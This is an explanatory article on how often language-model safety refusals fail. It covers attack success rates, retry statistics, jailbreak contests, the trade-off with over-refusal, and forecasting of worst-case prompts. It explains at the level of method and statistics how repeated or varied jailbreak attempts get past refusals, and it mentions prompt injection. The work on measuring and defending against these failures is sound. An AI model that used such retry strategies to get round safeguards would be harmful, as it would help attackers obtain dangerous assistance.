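# Residual failure rates of safety refusals in language models and how they are exploited

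## What a refusal failure rate measures

Developers train language models, the systems behind chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests that their policies disallow, such as a request for instructions to make a chemical weapon. Such a refusal is called a safety refusal. The training mostly works, but sometimes a model gives disallowed help when the policy calls for a refusal, which is a refusal failure. Some failures happen by chance, and others come from a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse.

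Such failures are uncommon in leading models, but not extremely rare. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results from the testing company Gray Swan, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing within one attempt to get help with chemical weapons, and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. Both model reports date from November 2026, and all four figures are rates per attempt under deliberate jailbreak attacks. Using a different unit can make the percentage ten times as high for the same model behaving in the same way.

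### The layers behind a refusal

What looks to a user like the model refusing can come from the model's training or from other safeguards in the product. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on example conversations, rewarding refusals of disallowed requests and useful answers to the rest. The developer can also add filters, usually smaller models that only classify text. An input filter reads the request before the main model answers it, and an output filter reads the reply and can stop it before the user gets it all. Account monitoring looks for patterns over many conversations and can lead to a suspension, which comes too late to stop the first harmful answer but may prevent later ones.

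Each of these is a safeguard layer, and a harmful request has to get past all of them to succeed. Developers have added layers as their models have become more capable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

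The residual failure rate is the share of harmful requests that still get help after every safety layer has been applied. It describes a whole product, not just the model. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The download doesn't include the developer's filters and account monitoring, so the copy has only its trained refusals unless whoever runs it adds other safeguards.

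### How testers compute the rate

The usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that end in a refusal failure under a stated attack and a stated judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out its parts. A tester starts with n harmful requests P₁ to Pₙ. Each goes through a transformation τ, which may add a jailbreak or leave the request as it is. The system L produces a response. A judge J, which may be a person, a rule or another model, compares the response with the original request and returns 1 for a refusal failure and 0 otherwise. With one response per request, the rate is the average of those ones and zeros:

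ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

Each symbol in that line depends on a decision by the evaluator, including which requests to test. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts with no jailbreak at all. A good part of that failure rate came from models correctly answering questions that were not prohibited. Some prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps, or how the subscription model of an adult website works. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable.

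How the requests are transformed matters at least as much. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes two uses of one collection of harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical harm. The original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests to the model directly and uses a different classifier to judge the responses. Both results are called HarmBench, but only the original measures how well a model's refusals withstand attacks.

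Judging methods vary too. Cruder ones search the reply for key words. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 public prompts on national security and public safety, gives the judge a separate rubric of four to seven yes/no questions for each prompt. All judges make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more as the true rate approaches zero.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate describes a combination of five things, not the model alone: the model, the procedure for drawing out harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and with what means) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

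### Per attempt, per request, per user

The denominator is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose five people each test a model with two harmful requests that nobody else uses, and try each request ten times. That makes 100 attempts on ten requests by five users. The judge finds four refusal failures. The table gives the failure rate for three ways those four failures could be distributed among the requests and users.

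| Where the four failures fall | Per attempt | Per request | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one request | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| On two requests, from two users | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| On four requests, from four users | 4% | 40% | 80% |

The per-attempt rate is the same in every row, so it doesn't show how many people got what they wanted. The per-user rate does, but it depends on how long each person kept trying. Someone who reads "80%" without knowing that each person tried twenty times will think the model is far worse than it is. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader can't tell from a percentage alone which one is meant.

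Real data show the same split. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. Its tracker lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8% per attempt, where an attempt is one user message. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 (26%) got at least one break. Those who succeeded averaged about 130 breaks each. The breaks were concentrated among a minority of participants, presumably because some were more skilled or persistent than others, and the per-attempt rate does not show this.

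Comparing failure rates that have different denominators can create a misleading difference. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The testers had sampled 392 responses to each request for the new method and judged the most promising one, but had sampled only one response for the older method. Some of the gap may reflect a better attack, but readers can't tell how much from the two percentages.

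A fourth denominator, all the messages a service handles, makes the failure rate look small. If one message in a thousand is a harmful request and the model fails to refuse 2% of those, a company could truthfully report a failure rate of either 2% of harmful requests or one in 50,000 messages.

### Why the rate is not zero

At each step, a language model computes a score for every word fragment in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next fragment at random according to those probabilities. A fragment with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. An exponential is never zero, so an unwanted opening to a reply keeps some probability unless the operator excludes unlikely fragments.

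Suppose, for simplicity, that a reply can open only as a refusal or as compliance, and that the temperature T is 1. If the refusal scores 6 points higher, the model complies about once in 400 samples. If further training widens the gap to 10 points, it complies about once in 22,000. The probability of compliance falls quickly as the gap widens but never reaches zero. Raising the temperature increases it. At T = 2, the 6-point gap has the effect of a 3-point gap at T = 1, and the model complies about once in 21 samples.

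A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability varies enormously between prompts. It is very near zero for most blunt harmful requests and higher for borderline ones, where the scores for refusing and complying are close together. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again. The mean flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0, so reducing randomness helps but does not make refusals dependable. At temperature 0 the model should pick the top-scoring fragment every time, and small numerical differences in how servers carry out the computation are a likely cause of the remaining flips.

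Training also cannot cover every prompt, because the possible prompts are practically endless. A developer trains on a finite set of examples and hopes that the refusal carries over to other wordings, languages and contexts. It usually does, but the procedure does not guarantee a wide gap for a phrasing that resembles none of the examples.

Making a model refuse more strictly lowers its failure rate but brings over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero, but no one would use it. This tradeoff exists because harmless and harmful requests often look alike. For example, "kill" can appear in a question about a frozen computer process or in one about murder. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a benchmark of 450 prompts that tests for this problem by mixing harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts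 that are unsafe. Models do badly on the harmless prompts if they react to alarming words, and on the unsafe ones if they answer everything.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public leaderboard for the FORTRESS benchmark, shows the trade-off between harmful help and over-refusal by pairing every adversarial prompt with a benign counterpart. Each model gets an average risk score for harmful help and an over-refusal score for refusing harmless requests. Lower is better on both scores, and a model can do badly on both. For a model with a given ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, changing how readily it refuses reduces one error and increases the other, but a model with better judgement can reduce both.

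### A measure that combines both errors

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on 1 December 2026 to combine the two errors in one number. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index draws on five evaluations. Four are its versions of public ones: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. OR-Bench provides harmless prompts whose wording could mislead a model into refusing. QCRI's *OR Bench* page documents another laboratory's use of the test, where the score is the fraction of responses that a judge model classes as accepted.

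The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This keeps disputes about what a model should refuse out of the score, but it also means the score doesn't cover the areas where those disputes are hardest. The categories come from a risk taxonomy by NVIDIA and Microsoft. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA says that testing both harmful and legitimate requests helps teams check that stronger safeguards preserve useful behaviour.

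Artificial Analysis computes its final score as a "refusal-weighted mean" of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusal because of the gravity of the harms. The size of that weight can decide the ranking. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and answers 98%. Under a plain weighted average, B scores higher until refusal carries about 82% of the weight. With two thirds of the weight on refusal, A scores 92.7 and B scores 96.0, even though B fails five times as often on harmful requests. The composite is a reasonable guide for a company choosing an assistant, but it is a poor measure of how often a model gives disallowed help, which the refusal rate on its own shows more directly.

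The index also deliberately tests proprietary and open-weight models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It says it aims to simulate how a motivated actor could engage with each model, and the choice suits that aim because such a person is unlikely to add filters. But a hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model behind its own filters would probably have a lower residual failure rate than the one in the table.

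### Average, persistence and worst case

Single-attempt benchmark figures measure how often a model fails on average across the test writers' prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page states that the benchmark's prompts are artificial rather than recorded from real malicious or vulnerable users, that it does not test sustained interactions, and that a good grade means a risk as low as or lower than that of a reference group of models, not an absence of risk. The average failure rate over a service's actual traffic could be higher or lower, and usually only the developer can measure it.

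ASR@N measures how often a model fails when a user retries. It is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. It grows with N at a rate that depends on how the chance of success on a single attempt varies across requests, so the average single-attempt rate does not determine it. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful prompts and found that the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% across most sampling settings. Over those settings, the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, because many prompts went from a practically zero chance of success to a small one.

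A model may refuse 99.9% of harmful requests, even from people who retry, and still have one jailbreak that gets it to answer harmful requests across a whole domain. An average over ordinary attacks puts no upper limit on the damage from the worst jailbreak anyone can find, so people who study the worst case use other measures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures an attacker's cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wants to grade individual jailbreaks much as the software industry grades security flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the proposed grades depend on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide its scope is and how easily someone can deploy it.

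## How a small rate becomes many failures

A 1% failure rate can produce many refusal failures if many people each make one harmful request, or if one person makes the same request many times. With many users, the average failure rate is enough to predict the number of failures. With retries, the outcome also depends on how much the chance of failure varies between requests, so two models with the same average failure rate can have very different outcomes.

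### Many users

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Suppose that one in 10,000 of them makes one disallowed request a week. (The true share is not public, so this is only an illustration.) That comes to 120,000 disallowed requests, and a residual failure rate of 1% means that 1,200 of them get help:

1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1% = 1,200 failures a week

At 1,200 failures a week, the total over a year is 62,400. Halving the failure rate reduces the total as much as halving the number of people who ask. To reduce this to one failure a week with the same users, OpenAI would need a failure rate of one in 120,000.

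The weekly total would also be steady. If the requests are independent, it has a standard deviation of about 35, so nearly every week would have between 1,100 and 1,300 failures. A developer could forecast the number of failures quite well without knowing which requests would cause them.

This calculation holds even if some requests are harder to get answered than others. A model that always answers 1% of harmful requests and never answers the rest produces the same expected 1,200 failures as a model that has a 1% chance of answering each one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a stream of prompts. If each harmful prompt targets a randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one failure depends only on the average failure rate.

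Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people, as OpenAI's figures on a different kind of sensitive conversation show. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares were roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. With 1.2 billion users, the same shares would be 1.8 million and 840,000.

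These figures count people in distress, not refusal failures, and most of those people may well have received a good answer. OpenAI also reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give a meaningful estimate of failures, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and the failure rate in ordinary conversations is probably much lower. Estimating the number of failures requires a failure rate and a request count from the same population, and outsiders rarely have both.

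### Many retries

Now take one person who makes the same harmful request again and again. Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets help, and suppose that p stays the same and that the attempts are independent. The model refuses one attempt with probability 1 − p. It refuses N attempts in a row with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of the N attempts gets help is everything else:

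1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 63.4% in 100, and 99.996% in 1,000. It reaches 50% at 69 attempts.

If each attempt has a small chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1/p attempts. A developer who cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes the attacker send 1,000 messages instead of 100 for the same chance of success. Sending the extra messages is a real obstacle by hand but a minor one with a program.

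### When some requests are harder than others

The formula is right for one request with a known p. It can be wrong when p is replaced by a model's average failure rate, because the model is more likely to answer some harmful requests than others. Suppose again that a model always answers one harmful request in 100 and never answers the other 99. Its average failure rate is 1%. Even after 100 or 1,000 attempts at each request, the share answered at least once is still 1%, because repetition doesn't help with a request that the model never answers.

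Real models fall between this extreme and the case where every request has the same chance of success. Researchers often describe how the chance varies across requests with the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). A small α means many requests have a chance of success very close to zero.

Beta(0.1, 9.9) has an average of 0.1/10, or 1%, but half of the requests have less than about a one in 16,000 chance of being answered per attempt. Only about 18% have a chance above the average. The table gives ASR@N, the share of requests answered at least once in N attempts, for three models with the same 1% average.

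| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | One request in 100 always answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 21.7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 37.3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 50.2% | 1% |

A test with a single attempt per request would give all three models the same score. After 100 attempts, the simple formula overstates the Beta model's ASR by a factor of about three. If attempts are independent, putting the average into 1 − (1 − p)^N gives an upper limit, because for a given average, the share of requests answered at least once is highest when every request is equally hard.

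Each refusal makes it a little more likely that the request is a hard one. A request picked at random from the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution has a 1% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. After n refusals, the chance that the next attempt works is 0.1/(10 + n), which is about 0.09% after 100 refusals and about one in 10,000 after 1,000. The chance falls because the easy requests have already succeeded and those that remain are mostly hard, not because the language model has changed.

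Even in the Beta model, the share of requests answered at least once rises from 1% to 22% over 100 attempts, and it keeps rising slowly after that. If each of the 120,000 people in the ChatGPT example tried their request 100 times, about 26,000 would get help at least once under this model, compared with 1,200 if each tried once. Limits on attempts, such as suspending an account after repeated refusals, can therefore matter as much as the failure rate itself.

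### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring ASR@1000 directly takes 1,000 attempts at every request, which is slow and expensive. Feng and colleagues developed SABER, a method that estimates it from far fewer attempts. The name stands for scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk, where "Best-of-N" means that the attacker keeps the most successful of N tries.

The tester chooses an attack method, a model and a judge, then tries each harmful request a small number of times, n, and counts the successes. If any of the three changes, the tester has to start again.

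Next, the tester looks for the Beta distribution that best explains the counts. If the chances of success follow Beta(α, β), the probability of seeing exactly k successes in n attempts at a random request is

Pr(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n and B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. This is called the Beta-Binomial distribution. A computer tries different values of α and β and keeps the pair that makes the observed counts most probable.

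A request with a one in 1,000 chance of success will go 100 attempts without succeeding about 90% of the time. If a tester estimates each request's chance by dividing its successes by its attempts, this request usually gets an estimate of zero, which predicts that it will never succeed, even in 1,000 attempts. The Beta-Binomial fit avoids this error by giving requests with no observed successes a low but nonzero chance.

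The last step extends the curve. After N attempts, the requests that are still unanswered are mostly those whose chance of success is below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a chance below a small number x is roughly proportional to x^α. Putting 1/N in place of x gives the main result, which is that the unanswered share falls in proportion to N^(−α):

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

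Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the part in square brackets does not depend on N. This kind of relationship is called a power law. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unanswered share by 10^(−α), which is 0.79 when α is 0.1 and 0.40 when α is 0.4. A larger α therefore means that retries pay off faster. (Feng and colleagues describe this the other way round at one point, but their own equation contradicts that description.)

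The version of SABER that did best in most of their tests starts from the ASR the tester has already measured at n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, 78.3% of requests are unanswered after 100 attempts. Multiplying by 0.79 gives a prediction of 62.2% unanswered after 1,000 attempts, or an ASR of 37.8%. The exact ASR is 37.3%.

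### How well the predictions hold up

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using all twelve combinations of three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, both small and now old. For each combination, they predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request and compared the prediction with the measured value.

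SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the shortcut that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve results the researchers list.

SABER's prediction for one attack on GPT-4.1 mini was less accurate than the average suggests, at 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low and two were too high. Most of the errors are small, but a safety tester would rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it, and anyone who uses the method should treat its estimates as slightly optimistic.

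The method also works with less data. When the researchers used 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. They also simulated a company that works from ordinary usage records, in which some requests have many attempts and others few. Using an average of 50 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@200 for the three attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. For one attack, the method predicted 78.3% and the shortcut predicted 63.3%, while the true rate was 83.3%.

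Running the calculation backwards shows how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers predicted that getting answers to 95% of the requests would take about 466 attempts per request, and it took 484. Their predictions were less accurate in two other cases, where they predicted about 382 attempts and it took 320, and about 197 and it took 223. These numbers may be easier to use than a percentage because a developer can compare them directly with how many messages an account can send before someone notices.

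The narrow range of outcomes tested is a bigger reason for caution than the size of these errors. In all twelve combinations, the true ASR@1000 was between 72% and 100%, so the researchers were predicting only the upper part of the curve. A developer whose model fails on 1% of attempts wants to know about the lower part, and a good result on weak models doesn't establish that the method works there.

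The Beta distribution assumes that every request has some chance of succeeding, so ASR@N approaches 100% as attempts increase. This assumption is especially important for strong models. In practice, a filter might block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues offer an extended formula in which a share π of the requests is unbreakable and ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt will fail 100 times in a row 99% of the time, and a test of that size can't distinguish it from an unbreakable one. An estimate for 100,000 attempts can therefore depend heavily on an assumption that the tester can't check with the data at hand.

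### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Ranking attack methods by their single-attempt success rates can also put them in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues compared two methods on GPT-4.1 mini. The method with the lower success rate on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the other.

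The same can happen when a buyer compares two models. Suppose model A always answers the same 3% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt. On a benchmark with one attempt per request, model A looks three times as bad. From the fourth attempt onwards model B is worse, and after 100 attempts it has answered 63% of the requests while model A is still at 3%. Which model is safer depends on how many times people retry after a refusal. Most ordinary users probably give up after the first, but someone who badly wants the answer will keep trying.

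Model A would still be the wrong choice if the 3% of requests that got through included the most dangerous ones. The attack success rate (ASR) counts every request equally, however harmful an answer could be, so a tester needs to look at which requests got through as well as how many.

### When the curve steepens

Before SABER, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) showed that attack success rises steeply and fairly predictably with the number of attempts, as Feng and colleagues recount. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a strong enough attack can change the growth in success from a slow power law to a much faster exponential.

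The explanation lies in the hardest requests. A power law arises when some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, because those requests hold out for a very long time. A strong attack can raise the chance for every request, including the hardest, to some minimum above zero. Once there is such a minimum, the unanswered share shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each attempt. Halder and colleagues write the unanswered share after k attempts as

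C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

where C is a constant and ν plays the part of α in SABER. The number μ reflects the minimum chance of success. If the minimum is zero, μ is zero too, and only the power law remains. A minimum of 0.1% would make no visible difference over ten attempts. Over 10,000 attempts it would leave fewer than one request in 20,000 unanswered, where the Beta(0.1, 9.9) model leaves half.

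In their experiments, Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, showed the steeper curve under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the power law. That is encouraging for developers of large models, but the result depends on the attack as much as on the model. A stronger attack could in principle produce the steeper curve in a strong model too, so someone who measures a power law with current attacks can't assume that it will hold for later ones.

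### Measurements from current models

Failure rates vary widely between recent models in Gray Swan's public contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched the Arena, its contest platform, in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money. In Hazard Hunt November '26, which ran from 16 to 27 November, attempts to break OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. The highest rate was 11.4%, for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

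If every attempt at a given model had the same chance of success, a participant would need about 231 attempts for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and about six for Nemotron. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the contest rates combine results from easy and hard targets and from skilled and unskilled participants.

The single-attempt rates for biological weapons on Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker also leave a wide range of possible rates for repeated attempts. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts of the same kind at each request, the share of requests that get help from GPT-6.2 Astra could be from 2.9%, if the model helps with the same few requests every time, to about 25%, if every request is equally likely to get help on each attempt. For Gemini 4 Neon, the range is 6.2% to 47%. iAfrica, a news site that covered the tracker's launch, reports that safeguards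 against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but gives no figures.

It does give figures for repeated attempts at a related weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. At least one of 15 attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.15% for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron. These are not refusal failure rates, because prompt injection differs from a harmful request made by the user, but they do show how much a modest number of retries can widen the gap between two models.

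The contest totals on the tracker appear to cover only the November contest, because the tracker lists 26 tested models beside them, compared with 147 for all of Gray Swan's contests since September 2024. In an earlier contest, run with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, participants achieved 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, according to Gray Swan (2025). The success rate was 3.4% per attempt, compared with 2.8% in November 2026. The drop is weak evidence that models have become safer, because the models and participants were different and the 2025 contest tested whether participants could get AI agents to carry out 44 specific harmful behaviours.

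The November totals also show how badly the simple retry formula can fail when people differ. If every participant had sent the average number of messages, each with the same 2.8% chance of a break, practically all of them would have succeeded, instead of 26%. The formula would predict a 26% success rate if each participant had sent about 11 messages.

Many participants may have sent a handful of messages and left, while a few sent tens of thousands. Others may have tried for days with methods that had almost no chance of working. The totals don't show whether people succeeded through persistence or skill. The difference matters to a developer because limiting the number of attempts would do a lot to stop people who succeed through persistence, but much less to stop a skilled attacker, who learns from each refusal and may need only a few attempts.

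## Why attackers look for the rare exception

A benchmark score is an average over the prompts in the test, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Failed attempts usually waste little time or money, so the attacker can keep trying. A model's worst-case behavior, meaning its response to the most effective prompt anyone finds, can therefore matter more than its average behavior.

### One good prompt among a thousand

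Suppose that an attacker has 1,000 differently worded prompts that all ask for the same disallowed help. For 990 of them, the model gives help once in 10,000 samples (0.01%). For the other 10, it gives help half the time. The average success rate is

(990 × 0.01% + 10 × 50%) / 1,000 ≈ 0.51%

The attacker doesn't know which ten prompts are the good ones. If they pick a prompt at random for each attempt, the first success takes about 196 attempts on average. The ten good prompts produce 98% of all successes, so a prompt that has just worked is almost certainly one of them. Trying it again has about a 49% chance of success, compared with one in 196 for a random prompt.

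The search is quick because the attacker keeps changing the prompt. Someone who picks one prompt at random and repeats it until it works has a 99% chance of picking one that rarely works, and needs about 9,900 attempts on average.

A tester can easily miss the ten good prompts. A test that samples one response to each of 100 randomly chosen prompts has about a 60% chance of finding no failures. Even a tester who could measure each sampled prompt's success rate exactly would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. The measured average would then be 0.01%, about fifty times too low.

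A second model that gives help 0.51% of the time whatever the prompt would have the same average, and the first success would take just as long. But that success wouldn't improve the attacker's odds, because the next attempt would still have only a 0.51% chance. Fixing ten prompts removes 98% of the failures in the first model, but no small group of prompts is responsible for the failures in the second.

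### An older argument from image recognition

Researchers in image recognition met a similar problem in the 2010s. Tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make an accurate classifier mislabel it. Researchers were puzzled that a classifier that made so few errors would mislabel pictures so close to ordinary ones.

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied this with an artificial task in which a neural network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One trained network made no mistakes on millions of random points, yet the researchers could still find errors by searching for them. They also proved that, for any classifier that gets a fixed share of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as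 the number of dimensions d grows.

Ford and colleagues (2019) made a related argument about real image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Adding random noise of typical size σ to each of a picture's d pixel values moves the picture a distance of about σ√d. If the classifier mislabels 1% of such noisy pictures, and all these errors lie beyond a flat boundary, then that boundary is only 2.33σ from the original picture, because a bell curve has 1% of its area beyond 2.33 standard deviations.

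With 10,000 pixel values, a typical noisy picture is 100σ from the original, about 43 times as far as the nearest error. Reducing the error rate helps surprisingly little. If the classifier mislabels one noisy picture in a million instead of one in a hundred, the distance to the nearest error only about doubles, to 4.75σ.

At an error rate of 1%, at least half of all noisy pictures lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever shape the error region has. Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors in real classifiers were about as far away as the flat-boundary calculation predicts.

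This argument applies only partly to text. It depends on a measure of distance under which a small change preserves meaning, and text has no obvious one. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Language models convert words into long lists of numbers, which form a high-dimensional space, but people using a chat service can send only words, so they can't reach most of that space.

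A similar result holds for strings of symbols. If every word in a 1,000-word prompt were an independent random draw, and one prompt in a million caused a failure, the average prompt would be no more than about 83 word changes away from a failure. But the words in real sentences depend on each other, and 83 changes can turn a request about a weapon into a harmless one, which the model can answer without failing. The theory makes it plausible that a model with a tiny average failure rate has failures close to most harmful prompts, but researchers have to measure how many usable exceptions a particular model has.

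### Measuring the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method meant to predict, from a test with hundreds of queries, what would happen with tens of thousands. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

A test that samples one response per query records only success or failure. Of two queries that the model refused, one might have a 1% chance of getting help and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues distinguish such queries by estimating p(x), the elicitation probability of each query x.

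The next quantity describes the top of the distribution. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches:

Pr(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

In the example with 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 works half the time, so Q(100) is 50%. Q(1,000) is a reasonable guess at how often the best of 1,000 prompts will work.

Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast three measures of risk. The last column of the table applies each measure to the same example.

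| Measure | Definition | Value for the 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries | 50% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold τ | 1%, with τ = 10% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | 99.9% |

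Worst-query risk matters most to an attacker who wants a prompt that works reliably, while aggregate risk matters most to a developer for whom a single failure would be a disaster. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt works well. The 990 weak prompts alone have an aggregate risk of 9.4%. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that enough queries could make it almost certain that someone would get harmful information, even when no single query routinely produced it.

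### Extending the tail

A test with 1,000 queries will usually contain no query as effective as the best one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate how well that query would work by extending the pattern among the best queries they do have. They first convert each elicitation probability to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in 10,000 gives a score of −2.22, 1% gives −1.53 and 50% gives 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a trend in it can be extended any distance and still convert back to a probability below 100%.

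They then take the ten highest scores in the test and look at S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. If they plot the logarithm of this share against the score, the points fall roughly on a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

A standard line-fitting method, least squares, gives a and b. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the best query in n, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back to a probability:

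ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ))

(The published formula has a minus sign in front of b, which doesn't follow from the equation for the line.)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that forms a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with the way a language model's prediction error falls as its training grows. This justifies trying the Gumbel distribution but doesn't prove that elicitation probabilities follow it, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

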